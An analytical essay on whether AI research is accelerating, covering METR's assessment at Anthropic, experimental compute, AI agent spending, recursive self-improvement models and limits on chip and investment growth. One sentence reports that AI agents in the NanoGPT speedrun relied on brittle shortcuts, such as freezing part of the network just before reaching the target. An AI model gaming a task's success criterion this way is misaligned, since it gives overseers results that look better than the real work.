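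Another early forecast has held up better than its author expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours. Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the author decided the prediction had been much too low.

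Public models reached up to 27 hours in November, so 24 hours looks like a good forecast after all. Growth from Opus 4.5's roughly five hours to 27 hours a year later would mean a doubling time of about five months, noticeably longer than 3.6 months, but the two figures come from different tasks, and the newer tasks are harder. The comparison mainly shows that it is unwise to revise a forecast because of one model with a very wide confidence interval.

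### What METR found at Anthropic

Public models can lag behind developers' internal models, and outsiders can only guess at most of the inputs. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

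METR had thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute meant that other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. The Jones model implies the same. Most of the METR staff on the project nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

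The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously estimated 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hadn't released.

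The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR used models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look faster. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

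OpenAI's data also suggest a smaller change. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024, though the two versions of the index may not be exactly comparable.

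The acceleration at Anthropic does not appear in METR's time horizons either. Ho and colleagues' formula links the capability index to the logarithm of the horizon, so if the index grows twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time should halve. But the doubling time has stayed at around three to four months. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate has not changed. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models from one company.

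METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against Todd's suggestion earlier in the year that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the recent jump. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

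The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up their work by assisting them and seldom makes important contributions alone. Infobae reports that employees in informal polls put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. They answered quickly, and making a researcher faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

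METR lists other reasons for caution. The index favours tasks a computer can check, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen recently, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

### How far can outsiders trust the result?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and admitted that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Even inside the company, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

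ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation for the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so add to the risk. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods. It is less persuasive for simple totals, such as how much compute the company uses for experiments. Outsiders would need those totals to judge whether inputs explain the acceleration.

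METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism that this makes METR a weak check on the company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of faster progress. None of this means the result is wrong. METR employees who saw the redacted data became more convinced of an acceleration, which is some evidence for it, but nobody outside can repeat their analysis.

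### Did compute for experiments grow too?

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Anthropic also uses compute to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in this experimental compute accounts for much of the acceleration METR credits to AI.

The argument uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

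*L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

Here *L* counts AI labour as well as human researchers, and *E* is again experimental compute. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they produce twice as many ideas to test, and each unit of compute becomes more valuable. A company that wants the most progress for its money would then also double its experimental compute. Progress doubles, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%.

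We can use the same model to estimate how much research inputs would have to increase. Suppose that bigger training runs and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, as they roughly did in Whitfill and colleagues' figures. If the contribution of training runs hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve 2.8 times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. The table gives our calculations, with labour and compute measured relative to their old growth paths.

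| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Increase in labour needed, with experimental compute on its old path | Increase needed in both, if they rise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 6.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.6 times | 16 times | 4.6 times |

If compute had stayed on its earlier trend, AI would have had to multiply Anthropic's research labour by 6.5 to account for METR's central estimate, which is a lot for tools that mostly assist people. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that AI coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the newer code was as good. Others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. A 2.8-fold increase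 in both labour and compute is easier to believe, so Tadepalli's explanation makes METR's result more plausible, though it attributes less of the progress to AI.

The weak point is that Tadepalli works out what a sensible company would do but doesn't measure what Anthropic did. Getting more compute for experiments means buying more chips or taking them from training and customers, and either could become expensive. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling to restore AI's share to 80%. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that ideas and compute were the remaining bottlenecks and that writing code no longer was one.

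How much credit AI gets also depends on the purpose of the calculation. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI neither increase would have happened, and METR's 80% is a fair description. Tadepalli's split is more useful for working out what would happen if compute stopped growing. It implies that a company with better AI tools but no extra compute would have got a little over half of the AI-related speed-up.

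### Spending on AI agents as a research input

AI agents are hard to place in the older categories of input. They run on chips, so their cost belongs with compute, but they write code and analyse results, which is labour. Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves them out.

OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents has grown quickly. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. TechRadar reported September figures of $1,500 and $11,000. The median's growth of 60% in a month can't last long, since at that rate it would rise about 280-fold in a year.

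*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports both the amount of work and its price. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one agent workday, and its agents now do 5.7 of these per researcher each day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Agent workdays per researcher, which rose 11-fold, are the only measured input that has grown nearly as fast as the fitted relation requires compute to grow.

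Agent workdays are a poor measure of useful labour, though, because agents often repeat work or produce results that people have to correct. OpenAI's own costs are also unclear, since list prices include a profit margin that the company doesn't charge itself.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than humans only on budgets below it. METR measured it using a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. People needed about 16 hours for each further 1% gain in speed, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

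METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised contest entry. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the entry by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. At the same rate of $150 an hour, OpenAI's median researcher uses agents that cost as much each day as two days of human work. On a task like this contest, much of that money would have bought more progress if spent on people, although newer models may do better and OpenAI can choose tasks that suit its agents.

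Researchers' own valuations of agents are more favourable. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the full team without them, agents multiply research labour by about 1.7. With Greenblatt's exponents, the compute answer implies a multiplier of only 1.3.

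A multiplier of 1.7 also means 5.7 agent workdays add about as much as 0.7 of a human workday, so each agent workday is worth roughly an eighth of a human one. In the model used for the table, this multiplier would make OpenAI's overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, even if its compute for experiments had stayed on its old path. That matches the ratio between OpenAI's 16.4 points a year and Epoch AI's 14. Both numbers are rough, but they suggest that agents could account for OpenAI's modest speed-up without any unexplained gain in efficiency. Explaining Anthropic's larger speed-up would require more productive agents, more compute for experiments or a slower starting point than OpenAI had.

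## Could AI that does research replace growing inputs?

The amount of research AI agents can do on a chip depends on the software. If a developer halves the computation its agents need, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The extra agents may find further improvements, which would allow still more agents to run. In principle, research labour could keep growing without new hardware, and AI progress would no longer need exponentially growing inputs.

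People call this recursive self-improvement but disagree about what the term covers. In a July note, METR (2026) says that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up even when chips, human researchers and other outside inputs stay fixed. Weaker feedback can still speed up progress but leaves it dependent on growing inputs.

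### How strong the feedback has to be

In the Jones model, algorithmic efficiency *A* grows at this rate:

*g*_A = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and compute for experiments is never scarce. Research input *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of agents. Replacing *R* with *A* gives:

*g*_A = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

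If λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress keeps speeding up, but if it is less than 1, progress fades.

If λ/β is 2, for example, keeping growth steady while efficiency doubles takes only 1.4 times as much research. The agents supply twice as much research, so growth speeds up. If λ/β is 0.5, steady growth takes four times as much research, but the agents still supply twice as much, so growth slows down.

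Research also needs experiments. If research input is *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α, as in Whitfill and colleagues' extended model, better algorithms increase labour *L* but leave experimental compute *E* where it was. The growth rate becomes:

*g*_A = *c* × *E*^((1−α)λ) × *A*^(αλ−β)

Progress now speeds up only if αλ/β is above 1. If labour's share α is a third, λ/β has to be above 3.

These formulas assume that the supply of AI labour rises exactly in line with *A*. But *A* usually measures training efficiency, while the number of agents depends on how efficiently they run. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill point out that the two match only if an AI's usefulness as a researcher rises in proportion to its effective training compute, but nobody knows whether it does.

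### A worked example

Ho and Whitfill estimate a λ/β of about 0.95 and a compute share of 0.67, which leaves a labour share of 0.33. The test value is 0.33 × 0.95, or about 0.31, well below the threshold. With the labour share of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues used by mistake, the value would be about 0.64, still below the threshold.

The table shows our calculations for a developer with a fixed stock of chips whose AI does all the research. For the last column, we also assume that λ is 1.

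| Labour's share (α) | Test value (αλ/β) | Time each doubling of efficiency takes, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (labour alone matters) | 0.95 | 1.04 times |
| 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.3 times |
| 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.7 times |
| 0 (compute alone matters) | 0 | 2.1 times |

A burst of fast progress is still possible when the test value is below 1. Suppose automation suddenly gives a developer 100 times as much research labour, and the labour share is 0.33. Algorithms at first improve about 4.6 times as fast as before. Each doubling of efficiency then cuts the pace by about 40%, so it returns to its old level after three doublings. We calculate that these doublings take about a year, compared with nearly two years at the old rate, when efficiency tripled each year. After that, progress is slower than it was before automation unless the developer gets more chips.

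If chips do keep multiplying, the feedback makes each increase go further. When the compute for agents and the compute for experiments grow at the same rate, algorithms improve at:

*g*_A = (λ/β) × *g*_compute / (1 − αλ/β)

With a test value of 0.31, that is about one and a half times the rate without feedback. In the earlier example, where compute grew 3.5-fold a year and the horizon doubled every 7.5 months, the doubling time falls to about six months. With a test value of 0.64, it falls to about four months. In both cases, halving the growth of compute still halves the growth of the horizon, so feedback below the threshold increases the effect of inputs but does not replace them.

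### How uncertain the two numbers are

Ho and Whitfill calculated compute's share from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raised the share to about 75%. They used the average of the two figures. Spending shares measure the importance of each input only if a company divides its budget sensibly. Even if OpenAI did, shares of 59% and 75% give test values of 0.40 and 0.23.

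The speed of algorithmic progress matters more. Ho and Whitfill assumed about threefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, which would make λ/β 2 and the test value 0.66. With a labour share of a third, algorithms would have to improve about 33-fold a year to reach the threshold, which is high but within Epoch AI's 80% interval.

Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity implies a 40-fold rate since 2024, which would push the test value just above 1. But this calculation pairs recent progress with input growth from earlier years. Developers' use of AI agents has grown greatly since then, and counting it would bring the estimate back down.

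Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by counting published papers. Their central estimates of λ/β were above the threshold of 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were wide and extended below it. But a count of language papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, which help train very deep networks, are common in language models but came largely from computer vision. If compute has a two-thirds share of research input, all three central estimates fall below the threshold.

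Part of the disagreement over intelligence explosions comes from this choice of input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* mainly weighs the feedback from AI researchers against diminishing returns, and measures past research effort by the number of human researchers. When labour is the only input, modest changes to the estimates move λ/β across the threshold, but when compute has most of the weight, the estimates have to be wrong by a factor of about three to do so.

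The Jones model may also fail for automated research. Economists built it for economies in which research input grows by a few percent a year, and automation could increase that input by orders of magnitude within a few years. It also places no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost instant progress, even though real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

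### Measuring the loop through capability

More capable agents may be worth more than a larger number of weak ones. As Ho and Whitfill remark, infinite copies of GPT-2 would do little for research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put capability into the loop, and multiply three quantities:

1. The returns to research, which they set at 1.
2. The percentage rise in research output when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capability index.
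3. The number of index points that better algorithms add, which is about 6.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the two quantities is above 1. Since the first is 6.5, the second must be above 1/6.5, which means each point must increase research output by at least about 15%.

To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no benefit at the start. By the end, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point, or a little under 60% of the required strength.

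Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the gain per point could also have risen recently without showing in the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Their calculation supports the claim that the loop was too weak over the whole period more than it supports any claim about its strength now.

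Research spending provides a separate check. Older estimates of how better models trade off against more copies suggest that one index point is worth roughly 15–30% more agents. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, they would then have to spend at least half of those budgets on running agents to reach the 15% threshold. Companies don't publish that share, but OpenAI reported in July that the proportion of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

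### What the NanoGPT speedrun shows

The NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest that METR used to measure expenditure horizons, gives more direct evidence of the cost of better algorithms. Contestants all train to a fixed level of accuracy on eight identical chips, so they can only get faster by changing the method. METR (2026) studied the 82 records that contestants set between May 2024 and April 2026, which together made training 33 times faster.

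METR estimated that this took about 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000. It interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model use each record's code and discussion to estimate how long the record took. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors', so METR raised them by 58%.

Each 1% gain cost around $200 of labour up to about the 19th record, and has cost about $2,500 since January 2025. By our arithmetic, contributors made training about 14 times faster in the early period and 2.3 times faster in the later one, even though they did roughly four-fifths of the work in the later period.

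The early figure leaves out most of the work behind the gains, because others had already done it elsewhere. The jump in work per 1% gain therefore doesn't by itself show that ideas became harder to find. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the records by the origin of their ideas. Contestants had taken or adapted the ideas for nearly all of the first 20 from existing research and software, and only one was an invention. A third of the later records were inventions. According to the AI judge, an invention took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a borrowed technique.

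After the jump, each percentage gain took about the same research input as contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones model, this means that β is close to zero. If that were true of AI research in general, even weak feedback from AI labour would make progress accelerate.

METR doubts that the effort required would stay flat over a wider range, and one doubling is too little to tell. With a β of 0.5, one doubling would have raised the effort by only 41%. The AI judge could easily have missed such a rise because it saw the finished code but not the failed ideas that took up most of contributors' time. It estimated about seven hours of work for one record that took its contributor 40 hours.

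The two contributors also said that remaining ideas were getting scarcer, but that better tools and intuition made up for it. So the inputs required may have stayed steady because contestants became more skilled as the problems got harder.

The best AI agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made gains of 1–1.5%, equivalent to only one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the changes relied on brittle shortcuts, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target.

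A developer may not get more from such agents by running more copies. METR compares research to picking apples from a tree. If agents can reach only the low branches, a second agent finds few apples that the first one missed, while people can still reach the higher branches. On this view, doubling the number of agents adds much less to research than the simple feedback model assumes.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8 gives a larger gain for the money than people do on budgets up to $3,300 if human work costs $2,500 for each 1% gain, but only up to $120 if it costs $1,000. METR tested agents working alone, whereas companies mostly use them alongside people. The Decoder notes that the study left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and models have improved since.

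The speedrun is weaker evidence on whether compute limits research at a leading company. The two contributors each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on chips, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. But their training runs took a few minutes at most, while testing an idea at the scale of a leading model can cost millions of dollars. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which uses the contest as a model of algorithmic progress, warns that the contest misses effects that depend on scale.

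### Is compute a hard limit?

The formula with a labour share α lets a developer make up for scarce compute with enough labour. Epoch AI objected that labour and experiments may be complements, like cooks and ovens, so that extra labour eventually becomes useless. In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson examines that objection using a more general formula:

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is zero, this is the earlier formula with equal shares. When ρ is negative, each input limits how much the other can speed up research. The table shows our calculations of how much research speeds up when labour grows and compute stays fixed, starting from a point where both inputs matter equally.

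| ρ | 100 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

A negative ρ stops the loop from accelerating forever, but the maximum speed-up depends heavily on its value. At −0.2, the limit is the 30-fold speed-up mentioned earlier, which would fit a decade's work into four months if it lasted that long. At −1, even unlimited labour would only double the pace.

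Critics of the more pessimistic values of ρ argue that a value closer to zero fits the history of AI research better. Between 2012 and 2025, compute for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold, while research labour grew only a few thousand-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and both inputs mattered equally in 2025, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up research by only about 1%. That is hard to believe, because a few small teams made major advances in that period.

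The historical argument is weaker if researchers need large experiments rather than raw compute. Suppose a company has enough compute for 1,000 experiments, each 1% of the size of its biggest training run. If its total compute and its biggest run both grow tenfold, it can still run only 1,000 experiments of that relative size. In that case, the supply of useful experiments has barely grown since 2012, and history offers little evidence about what happens when research labour grows much faster than that supply.

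Whitfill and Wu tested both versions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Labour and compute were strong substitutes when they measured compute directly, so a software-only acceleration looked possible. But when they accounted for the growing size of experiments, the two inputs were almost perfect complements, and extra labour achieved almost nothing without extra compute. The results differed because of different assumptions about what an experiment is, and the data on compute and wages were rough.

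Better algorithms might ease the bottleneck. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Both research inputs then double when efficiency doubles, and the test value returns to λ/β, or 0.95 on Ho and Whitfill's numbers. However, this works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of the same ability as before. If they need to know how a method behaves at the largest scale the company can afford, a more efficient algorithm gives them a better model for the same compute but doesn't let them run more experiments.

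A fixed supply of chips also limits the size of training runs. Some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale, as the transformer did compared with older designs. If most future improvements are like that, better algorithms will eventually add little without larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this limit may be avoidable. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing, and might have found different ones if they had expected compute to stay fixed.

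### Tasks that AI can't do

Even with ample compute, the loop could stall on work that still requires people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it gets more research out of each unit of compute, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, abundant work on one task can't fully make up for a lack of work on another.

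If people still have to do a tenth of the work and nothing can substitute for that part, making AI labour free would speed up research by at most ten times, because people would spend all their time on that tenth. Going further would require AI that can do the remaining tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about models that include the number of AI researchers but not which tasks they can do.

AI's uneven abilities could also produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold improvement, and further work on that part can't raise the total gain above twofold. Some improvements also have ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast.

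The time needed to develop each generation of AI also matters. Above the threshold, the basic equation predicts infinite efficiency at a finite date, because each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth requires the time between AI generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, growth could still be faster than exponential, but efficiency could not become infinite at a finite date.

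### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a test value between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than any of the central estimates so far.

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives a similar answer when adjusted for the fact that experiments also limit the speed of research. With labour's share at a third, a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity makes research only about 1.6 times as fast, and the loop is about five times too weak. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the loop is about 11 times too weak. We calculated these figures ourselves, and they share the weaknesses of the original calculation, including its use of an average over 16 index points.

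Naam also points to how little research AI completes alone. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. In a chart from Anthropic, Claude works with people on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completes none autonomously. This is good evidence that developers haven't automated research yet, but weaker evidence of how strong the loop would be if they did.

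In the follow-up *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel helps them finish many problems sooner but adds little to their ability to solve harder ones. Historical estimates of λ/β already include the usual duplication among researchers, so this limit lowers the test value only if agents duplicate one another's work more than people do. Copies of one model probably do, since they have the same knowledge and habits.

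The most serious reply is that the feedback loop is getting stronger, so a measurement from the past year may soon be outdated. Each gain in capability seems to help researchers more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A fivefold gap is also small in a field where the use of agents can grow 100-fold in six months, though the value of their work has grown much less.

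Another reply is that none of the proposed bottlenecks has strong evidence behind it. In their July note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe their own calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is fair, because plausible rates of algorithmic progress put the test value anywhere from well below the threshold to slightly above it.

*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 summary of the debate, reports a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel expects the same persistence and skill to work on AI research, which also has many fairly easy improvements left to find.

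The comparison shows how quickly AI can go from useless to better than people, which is a reason not to treat today's success rates as a lasting limit. But a computer can check a formal proof with little compute, while the only sure test of a new training method may be a very large training run. AI's progress in AI research should therefore be most like its progress in mathematics in areas where tests need little compute, such as making models run faster.

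METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle the dispute either. *Iron Makes Iron* reports sceptics' objection that the company's spending on compute has grown even faster. Speed alone is a poor guide to whether the loop has crossed the threshold at which it sustains itself. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether the loop sustains itself, and a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

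An experiment would be more informative. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each team achieves. If teams with little compute did nearly as well, the case for a hard compute limit would be much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, in which companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

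## How long can inputs keep growing, and what happens if they slow?

On most estimates, AI research can't yet keep speeding itself up on a fixed stock of chips, so fast progress still depends on developers getting more compute every year. A developer's training compute is roughly the product of four things:

world spending on AI chips × computing power per dollar × the developer's share of the world's AI compute × the share of that compute it uses for training

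The growth rates of these factors multiply too. If spending grows 1.7-fold in a year, computing power per dollar 1.5-fold and a developer's share of the total 1.3-fold, the developer's training compute grows 3.3-fold, even if the share of its compute used for training stays the same.

| What grows | Latest yearly growth | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the largest data-centre companies | 1.7-fold | Cash flow, then investors, then the size of the economy |
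| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | How soon better chips arrive |
| New computing power sold (the first two rows combined) | 2.5-fold | Factories, memory, electricity and buildings |
| Leading developers' share of AI compute | About 1.3-fold | Can't exceed 100% |
| Training's share of a developer's compute | Not public | Can't exceed 100% |

Growth in the last two rows is temporary, because a share that has reached 80% can grow by at most another 25%, to 100%. Spending has a similar limit, because it can't keep rising forever as a share of companies' cash or of the whole economy.

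### Spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. In January, Wall Street analysts expected about $485 billion of AI investment in 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

Epoch AI found that investment by these four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing about 23%. On those trends, investment would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

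Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together invested $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four companies had a combined shortfall of about $27 billion.

Companies now have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing investment faster than their income grows. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion from shares and Meta is seeking $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors seem less comfortable than before, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results.

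Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to chips and data centres for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Most of that debt has some protection from Broadcom or Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. But lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, charging 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

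The deals are good evidence that a fast-growing AI company can borrow far more than it earns. But they depend on a few large suppliers agreeing to cover losses, and they came before the October share sell-off. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies will invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That is at most about 60% more than the four companies plan for 2026, so even this high estimate implies slower growth.

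The size of the economy is a more distant limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI investment near $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If investment grew 70% a year while world output stayed the same, it would reach about 8% of output after four years.

### Chips and what they cost

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Google's chip shipments is growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments for these chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

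For now, physical supply seems to limit compute growth more than money does. In *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, 鲍 and 张 quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that supply meets only about 70% of demand. They list memory, silicon wafers and electricity among the possible bottlenecks. Broadcom told investors that land, power and building shells would determine when new capacity came online. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

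Better chips let each dollar buy more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was so uneven that a forecast based on either the earlier or the later part of this period alone would be badly wrong. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

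Part of any future gain could also come from switching to cheaper suppliers, but only until everyone has switched. In Epoch AI's data, Google's v6e chip offers about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays close to the cost of production while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

### Shares that can rise only once

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI together used about 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total was probably still below half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller developers and other uses, such as recommendation systems and image generation.

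OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total roughly tripled, so its share rose by about a third. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and these growth rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the slower growth in chip sales, they would reach 80% in three years.

After that, leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. If computing power per dollar rises 49% a year, AI investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually to keep compute growing fourfold. Investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $19 trillion in 2030, which is hard to imagine unless AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then.

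Developers could keep training runs growing for a shorter time by giving them a larger share of compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release. If training's share rose from 10% to 50%, training runs could grow fivefold without any increase in total compute. That would sustain fourfold annual growth for about 14 months, but it would leave less compute for experiments.

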